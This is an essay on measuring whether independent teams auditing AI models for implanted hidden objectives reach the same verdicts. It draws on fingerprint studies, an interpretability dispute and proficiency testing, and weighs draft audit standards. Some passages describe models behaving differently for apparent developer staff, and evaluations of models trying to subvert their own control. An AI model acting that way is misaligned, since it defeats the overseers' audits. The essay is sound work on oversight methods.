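The number of matching minutiae a fingerprint examiner marked predicted that examiner's own decision much better than it predicted another examiner's. An examiner who marked 10 had a 90% chance of identifying the finger, but the first examiner had to mark 17 for a different examiner to have a 90% chance of doing so. Once the first examiner's decision was known, the count added almost nothing to a prediction of the second examiner's decision. If audits work the same way, knowing which features one team found would help little in predicting another team's verdict once the first team's verdict is known.

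That analysis counted the marks but ignored their positions. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016) compared where examiners placed their marks. When examiners had first studied only the crime-scene print, half of their markups included at least one point that no other examiner had marked. As with the cosine threshold for features, the researchers had to decide how close two marks must be to count as the same. They chose a radius of 0.38 mm after trying several, and warn that the choice substantially changes the measured reproducibility.

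Examiners who judged a print good enough to identify someone nearly always marked most of the points that a majority had marked. Those who judged it less useful often marked fewer than half of them. This is the closest thing to evidence that people who see the same details reach the same conclusions, but Ulery and colleagues suggest that examiners may also reach a tentative decision early and then mark the print accordingly. In the 2014 study, most examiners were much more likely to mark seven matching points than six, and seven was about the number at which they began to make identifications. Ten examiners worked under rules that required 12 matching points, and they were much more likely to mark 12 than 11.

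Those ten examiners marked more points than everyone else, but the 12-point rule didn't make them less willing to identify a finger. They identified one for 69% of the pairs, compared with 62% for everyone else, a difference that chance could explain.

The comparison with SAEs fails here because a team trains its dictionary before it reaches a verdict, so the verdict can't influence the directions of the features. It can influence which features the team reports, and a measure of overlap based on those reports would have the same problem as the fingerprint marks. Fingerprint marks also refer to places on one image, where a ridge either ends or doesn't, while two features can point in different directions and both be valid parts of a good dictionary. An examiner has only the prints, but an auditor can also question the model, so two teams with different features can still reach the same answer.

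Standard rules for marking details don't necessarily make the marking more accurate. In *Accuracy and reliability of feature selection by Chinese fingerprint examiners*, examiners who used a standard annotation system marked more correct minutiae but also more false ones. A shared method of labelling features could likewise help teams find more real features but also lead them to report more spurious ones, so any trial of such a method should count both.

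### Two explanations of one network

In a well-known dispute about a small network, two teams emphasised different internal properties and reached conflicting conclusions. The network learned to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Given two of them, the network had to name the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

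Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and kind of network but concluded that it sorts permutations into sets called cosets. One coset contains the 24 permutations that put object 1 in position 5. On this account, a neuron helps determine whether the result belongs to a particular coset, and enough of these tests identify the result uniquely.

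Both groups found that the network's weights were concentrated on a few of the mathematical patterns that the matrix account uses, and that its outputs correlated with a quantity calculated from the matrices. Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlation. Except in the simple case where each matrix is a single number, they couldn't find evidence that the network stored the matrices or multiplied them. They also found that in 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, the values of more than 99% of neurons clustered by coset, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

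They backed up their account with interventions. For example, they replaced the function that sets negative values to zero with one that makes them positive. The networks then made smaller errors, as expected if the coset account is right.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each earlier team had described a real property of the neurons but had left out how the neurons work together. In their account, the network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices shuffle those vectors among themselves. With five objects, a typical set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For one input to a single neuron, this structure is mathematically equivalent to having both the matrix property and the coset property, so each team had observed part of it.

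The new account also explained the old puzzle of why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix pattern much more often than another of the same size. The common pattern needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100, because the smallest sets of vectors they can shuffle have 5 and 10 members, respectively.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into computer programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good explanation should make this shortcut possible. Across 100 networks, the program based on their own explanation took about a third as long as checking every input and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks. The program based on cosets never proved anything above 0%. That doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the translation from an informal explanation to a program may be too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues'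 own program also proved nothing for about half of the networks, and many of those turned out not to fit their explanation.

They also repeated the interventions by Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction as before. An intervention can therefore produce the result a hypothesis predicts even when the hypothesis is false, so an audit team that supports its verdict with a single successful intervention could easily accept a false hypothesis.

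Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite the dispute as a reason for the field to agree on guidelines and to keep reviewing papers after publication. Both conflicting papers had passed peer review. Lan and colleagues say differences in method made the two studies impossible to compare. That is only partly right, because the task and architecture were the same and Stander and colleagues went through the earlier evidence point by point. The groups lacked a test that could decide between their explanations.

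The dispute concerned how the network works, and everyone agreed about what it does. Auditors may settle a disagreement about a hidden objective more easily, because they can look for the behaviour in the model's answers. But reconciliation took about ten months for the permutation network, even though it was tiny and the researchers could try every possible input. Auditors working shortly before a release would have far less time and a far larger model.

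### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have given several teams the same blinded models and recorded both how much their features overlapped and whether their verdicts agreed. Dictionary studies don't go as far as a verdict, and auditing games haven't varied the dictionary.

The organisers would prepare a set of target models, some with implanted objectives and some benign, and each team would audit all of them without being told which were which. For a random third of the targets, all teams would use one shared dictionary of features. For another third, each team would use its own dictionary, and for the rest, teams would have none. The last group is needed to tell whether teams agreed because of the features or because they had asked the model similar questions. To separate the effect of the random seed from other differences, some teams' own dictionaries should differ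 from the shared one only in the seed, while others should also differ in size, design and training text.

Besides measuring overlap between whole dictionaries, the organisers should have each team list the features it relied on for each target before it submits its verdict. They could run those features on a common collection of texts and compare both their directions and when they are active. This would give a separate overlap figure for every pair of teams on every target. Comparing whole dictionaries would give each pair only one figure for the entire study if all the targets come from the same original model and the teams keep their dictionaries throughout. Six teams would then yield 15 figures, too few to relate overlap to agreement with any confidence.

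Simply correlating those figures with agreement would still be misleading, because an objective with obvious traces would lead teams to the same features and the same verdict, even if the features played no part in the verdict. Randomly assigning dictionaries deals with this problem, as long as the organisers spread easy and hard targets evenly across the groups. They should also rotate the shared dictionary, because one unusually good or bad dictionary could otherwise determine the result.

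Investigator agents could run a smaller version now, changing only the dictionary and keeping the agent, instructions and prompts fixed. To detect a rise in agreement from 50% to 60% with 80% power, a study would need about 390 pairs of runs with a shared dictionary and 390 with separate ones, or about 1,560 audits if the pairs are independent. AuditBench repeats each behaviour in four models, so the study would need more than that, but AuditBench ran more than seven times 1,560 audits.

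Training several large SAEs would probably cost more than the audits. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their targets based on Qwen 3 14B, which is about a fifth the size of the Llama model, so SAEs for these versions would be cheaper to train. Some of these models don't clearly show their documented behaviour, so the organisers would first have to confirm that each target does.

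If agreement rose with a shared dictionary, the hit rate and false-alarm rate would show whether the teams had become more accurate or had begun to make the same mistakes. If agreement stayed the same, the lists of features would help explain why. Teams might have relied on different features from the dictionary, interpreted the same features differently, or hardly used the dictionary. In the last case, their verdicts should be similar to those for the targets they audited without one.

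## What a standard could require

Developers are about to rely on outside auditors before anyone has shown that teams that find similar features in a model reach similar verdicts. A technical standard could set a minimum for agreement between verdicts, set a minimum for feature overlap, or only require teams to report both. The draft clauses below, including their figures, are invented for illustration.

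| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Two teams shall audit the same panel of 40 blinded target models. Their verdicts shall match on at least 80% of them. |
| Overlap | Each team shall train a dictionary on the target model by the recipe in the annex. At least 60% of one team's features shall have a one-to-one match in the other's dictionary. |
| Reporting | Each team shall report its verdicts, its agreement with a second team and, if both used dictionaries, their feature overlap. No minimum applies. |

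### A minimum for agreement

Suppose the panel has 10 models with implanted objectives and 30 benign ones. The table compares one pair of competent teams that work independently to three pairs that cheat.

| What the two teams do | Raw agreement | Positive agreement | Cohen's kappa | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit independently and well | 79% | 61% | 0.46 | 80% | 10% |
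| Clear every model | 100% | undefined | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Flag every model | 100% | 100% | undefined | 100% | 100% |
| Submit one shared, mediocre audit | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 50% | 10% |

On average, only the honest teams fall short of the 80% minimum. Using a different statistic would prevent some of the cheating, but not all. Positive agreement can't be calculated for teams that clear everything, but teams that flag everything get a perfect score. Teams that share one audit also get a perfect score on kappa.

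A better remedy is to score verdicts against the known answers. A standard could, for example, require each team to flag at least 80% of the implanted models and at most 10% of the benign ones. Teams that clear every model would then fail because they miss every implanted objective, and teams that flag every model would fail because they raise 30 false alarms. The shared audit would also fail because it finds too few of the objectives.

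The organiser should keep the proportion of implanted models secret and change it between rounds. A team that knows the panel has 10 implanted models can stop searching once it has found 10 and clear the rest without examining them. But kappa varies with this proportion, so if the standard set a fixed minimum kappa, the organiser's choice of proportion could decide whether a pair of teams passed. The standard can avoid this by setting separate requirements for implanted and benign models.

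Once a standard sets hit rates and false-alarm rates, a minimum for agreement adds very little. Two teams can give opposite verdicts on a model only if one of them is wrong. If both have a hit rate of at least *h* and a false-alarm rate of at most *f*, their raw agreement must be at least

$$2h-1 \ \text{on implanted models} \quad\text{and}\quad 1-2f \ \text{on benign models}$$

With the rates above, that is 60% and 80%. Requiring more agreement can do harm, because it favours teams that miss the same models. If two pairs of teams have the same hit rates, a developer should prefer the pair that agrees less on implanted models, so the organiser should publish how many of those models both teams missed.

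A panel of 40 is also too small for a precise test. If the pass mark is 8 of the 10 implanted objectives, a team with a true hit rate of 80% has a 32% chance of failing, and a team with a true hit rate of 60% has a 17% chance of passing. If the weaker team could take the test four times, it would pass at least once about half the time. The organiser should therefore use new models in each round and publish every attempt. Combining the results of four rounds, with a pass mark of 32 of the 40 implanted objectives, lowers the weaker team's chance of passing to below 1%.

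Teams could still copy from each other. Sealing the verdicts and letting the organiser choose the pairs both help prevent this. The organiser could also give the two teams versions of a model that look alike, one implanted and one benign, so a team that copied would probably give the wrong answer.

The total hours needed for a panel depend mainly on how long each audit takes. At the pace of the sandbagging game, two teams would need 3,840 hours for one panel. At the pace of the saboteur audit, they would need 32 hours, and an agent would have to work on the transcripts beforehand.

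### A minimum for overlap

Overlap is much easier to measure with precision, because a dictionary has thousands of features. With 16,384 features and an overlap of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points if the features are treated as independent. But if two teams follow the same recipe correctly, their overlap depends mostly on the recipe and the target model, so the clause would test whether the teams followed instructions and reveal very little about their skill as auditors.

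Dictionary overlap is also easy to game. Teams that load the same dictionary overlap completely, and teams that train with the same seed, data and code will get nearly the same dictionary. To prevent this, the organiser could assign different seeds and inspect the training logs. It could also train several dictionaries itself to learn the normal range of overlap for the recipe. An overlap far above that range would suggest copying, so the standard would need a maximum as well as a minimum.

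Even if the standard requires separately trained dictionaries, a team could inflate its overlap score by training several and keeping only the stable features (about half of them in the GPT-2 study). The remaining features could reach an overlap of 95% or more with a newly trained dictionary. The deleted features would include rare ones, and a feature for a hidden objective could be among them. To prevent this, the standard would also need to set a minimum dictionary size and reconstruction quality.

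The clause might also push auditors towards weaker tools, since the best black-box tools beat SAEs on AuditBench. A team that relied on black-box tools would have to train a dictionary it did not need or fail the standard. Overlap gives a precise number, but nobody has shown that it predicts verdicts, so the extra work is hard to justify.

### A duty to report

A reporting clause gives teams little reason to game the figures, because no team fails for low ones. But a developer could still commission five pairs of audits and publish only the pair that agreed best, or a team could word its verdicts so vaguely that they matched anything. To prevent this, teams should register each audit before it starts, along with the rule for matching verdicts and how detailed verdicts must be. They should then publish the four counts used to calculate the agreement figure, the method used to calculate the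 overlap figure, and the features each team relied on.

This clause sets no minimum quality, so two teams that miss every objective would comply by reporting that result. Buyers or insurers might set their own minimum. A customer who reads that two auditors agreed on 95% of models could easily conclude that the models are 95% safe. Publishing hit rates next to agreement would make that mistake less likely.

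| | Agreement | Overlap | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows about safety | Little without hit rates and false-alarm rates | Almost nothing directly | Depends on whether it includes hit rates |
| Cost | Auditors' time and new models each round | Training large SAEs | Up to the sum of the other two |
| Precision | Low with 40 models | High, but for one recipe only | The same as for each measure |
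| Ease of gaming | Easy as drafted, much harder with known answers | Easy, and hard to prevent | Mostly by selective reporting |

The reporting clause is the best of the three drafts, provided it includes results on models with known answers. If a standard later sets a minimum requirement, hit rates and false-alarm rates are a better basis for it than agreement or overlap.

### What proficiency testing offers

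Laboratories that test blood, food or drinking water already face a similar check, called proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and scores their results. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets out the competence requirements for organisers, including precautions against collusion and falsified results. Another, ISO 13528, covers the statistics.

The organiser first prepares a batch of samples and checks that they are alike and will stay stable until the laboratories test them. It then settles an assigned value, which is its best estimate of the right answer. For a measurement, it usually converts each laboratory's result *x* into a score:

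$$z=\frac{x-x_{pt}}{\sigma_{pt}}$$

Here *x<sub>pt</sub>* is the assigned value and σ<sub>pt</sub> is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. Suppose a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the acceptable spread is 1. A laboratory that reports 12.5 gets a score of 2.5. By the usual convention, a score within 2 of zero is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more calls for action.

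Most of this carries over to audit teams.

| Proficiency test | Audit panel |
|---|---|
| Sample | Target model |
| Assigned value | The implanted objective, or nothing |
| Check that samples are alike | Check that every team has the same weights |
| Check that samples are stable | Check that nobody has leaked the answers |
| Score for each laboratory | Hit rate and false-alarm rate for each team |

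An audit verdict is a category rather than a measurement, so it has no *z* score. ISO 13528 also covers results of this kind. The organiser can take the assigned value from knowing how it made the sample, from experts, or from the most common answer among the participants. Only the first suits audits well. If the most common verdict counted as correct, teams would pass by agreeing with one another, and an objective that most of them missed would count as absent.

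Laboratories often know which samples are tests and may take more care over them. Audit teams could do the same if they recognise a test model, which they might do from the traces of its narrow training. Giving the benign models harmless training of the same kind would make the two harder to tell apart. The organiser could also give a team several versions of a model that is close to release, say five, with the actual candidate hidden among test versions with known answers. That would measure the team's hit rate on models nearly identical to the candidate, but the developer would have to produce the test versions at its busiest time.

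Unlike a water sample, a target model can respond differently depending on who appears to be testing it. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but models answered apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. Two equally good teams could therefore get different answers if only one introduced itself as the developer's staff. A standard should specify what teams tell the target about themselves, or at least require them to record it.

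### Who would make and guard the models

Implanting an objective in a frontier model requires access to its weights, so the developer has to be involved. But the developer should not control the test, because it pays the auditors and benefits when they look reliable. It could choose objectives that are easy to find or give hints to an auditor it likes. Auditors should not run the test either, because they would be testing their competitors.

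One alternative is a government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the sandbagging game. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its staff would need unusual skills, because the test is only as good as the models they build.

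The organiser could write the training data, and a small group at the developer, with no contact with the auditors, could train the models on the developer's own computers. The organiser would then check that each model shows the behaviour implanted in it, since several AuditBench models failed such a check. Before the round, the organiser could publish a cryptographic hash of the answer key, a short code that reveals nothing about the key but would no longer match if anyone changed it.

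A panel is no longer a fair test once the answers are known, so published models such as AuditBench's are useful only for practice. The organiser would also have to secure each new panel as carefully as the developer secures its other models, because some models in the panel would have learned harmful behaviour.

### What existing rules require

None of the main laws, codes and proposals sets a figure for agreement between auditors. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most explicit about scientific rigour. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the results are true in the test setting), external validity (they hold outside it) and reproducibility (they come out consistently when someone repeats the work).

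The Code describes reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, techniques, code and conditions. A second team could meet that description by rerunning the first team's code. This would catch mistakes in the calculation, but it wouldn't show whether a team that chose its own prompts and tools would reach the same verdict. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators in many cases, but it doesn't require two of them to examine the same question.

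President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

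*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can keep its promise by hiring a single auditor, which would leave no second verdict to compare. The auditor's task is to judge whether the company's controls work, which is a broader question than whether one model has a hidden objective.

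Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence means. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, goes further. It would require frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year and every six months after that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would grant the licences.

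Licence applicants would propose a plan with their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Center's director would have to find every element adequate. Regulations would later set minimum requirements for audits. Each audit report would have to describe its scope, methods and limitations. The director could also order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

That power is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring a second verdict. But the draft does not define what counts as reproducing a finding, specify what should happen if the second auditor disagrees, or require the second auditor to work without seeing the first report. Regulators could fill these gaps without a new law. Since the director has to judge whether an applicant's methods are adequate, the licensing rules could require each applicant to audit a blinded panel. A panel would also help the Center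 test how well evaluation metrics and methods work, which the draft makes its responsibility.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. At that level, audits cover the company as a whole, and auditors get more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

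The levels rise with access, scope and independence from the company's claims. These all matter, but they describe what goes into an audit. A team with complete access can still miss a hidden objective, and two teams at the same level can contradict each other. Brundage and colleagues also want procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible and audit criteria to be protected against gaming. Results on a blinded panel would add a direct measure of how well auditors perform at each level.

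### Whether embedded evaluators answer the same question

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR now have access similar to an employee's. Other evaluators have less access, so if one of them disagreed with METR about a model, that difference could easily be the reason.

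OpenAI chose four organisations in November, and at least two of them are answering different questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If Apollo found that the models are trying to subvert control and Transluce found that OpenAI's evaluations are good, the two findings would neither agree nor conflict.

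The two scopes overlap at one point, because Apollo will also examine whether evaluations can elicit subversion, which is close to Transluce's question about deception. Both teams could judge whether a particular OpenAI evaluation would expose a model trying to deceive its overseers. They would need to use the same version of the model and seal their answers before comparing them. That would produce at least one pair of comparable verdicts with very little extra work.

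Developers have practical reasons to divide the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside laboratories usually apply their own methods to a particular risk. In one case that involved expensive retraining of an open-weight model, OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods "rather than repeat similar work". Four teams will probably find more problems if each examines a different risk than if they all examine the same one. But if no two teams examine the same question, nobody can learn how often two teams would reach different verdicts.

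If a developer fixes a model between two audits, it should keep a copy of the original for the second team. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is reasonable for a security flaw. But a second team that starts after the fix audits a different model, and the two teams may disagree only because the fix worked.

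OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitment under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible and approves of the organisations OpenAI chose, but argues that the pilot falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. Access affects agreement between teams as well as the quality of their audits, since two teams that see only what the developer selects may agree because they share the same gaps.

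Close contact with a developer could have a similar effect. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors may become friends with the staff and find it difficult to criticise them. Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Both points are plausible, but two teams that interview the same engineers may agree only because they adopted the same explanation of a model's behaviour. At least one team in a comparison should therefore reach its verdict before it talks to staff.

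### Waiting for better methods or measuring now

Lan and colleagues want the interpretability field to develop its own guidelines, and they give good reasons for not fixing strict rules yet. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms that don't fit into papers. Experts would turn the practices that held up into guidelines, which would stay open to revision. The guidelines would set only minimal requirements, such as running a method on random models to check that it finds no meaningful results there, and reporting failures as well as successes.

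They also warn that nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. A study that passes a checklist can look more rigorous than it is, and an early standard can lock in assumptions that later prove wrong. For example, a clause based on feature overlap would tie auditors to SAEs, even though researchers still disagree about whether different dictionaries should match.

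Any minimum chosen today would also be arbitrary. The only published case of several human teams auditing the same model for a hidden objective involved four teams. A committee that required 80% agreement could not know whether good teams usually reach 60% or 95%. The minimum could exclude the best auditors if it were too high, or officially approve weak ones if it were too low.

These strong arguments against minimums hardly count against measurement. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as one precedent. This set of rules from 2001 lists the minimum information that researchers must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat the work. A reporting clause would do much the same for audits. The practical testing that Lan and colleagues call for also requires someone to collect results.

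Delay also has drawbacks, because the audits are going ahead anyway. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit, yet six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Boards and governments will rely on the auditors' verdicts without knowing how often a second team would disagree. Some evidence will also be lost permanently. After two teams have discussed a model, nobody can find out what each would have concluded alone, and early versions can't be audited if their developers have deleted them.

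Measurement could start small. Whenever two organisations audit the same developer, they could agree on one shared question, examine the same saved version of the model and seal their verdicts before talking to each other. Meanwhile, investigator agents could take a blinded panel, so that organisers could find its flaws before human teams spent hundreds of hours on it. The developers could publish the early results as trial data, without a pass mark, so that no auditor would lose its licence over a poor result.
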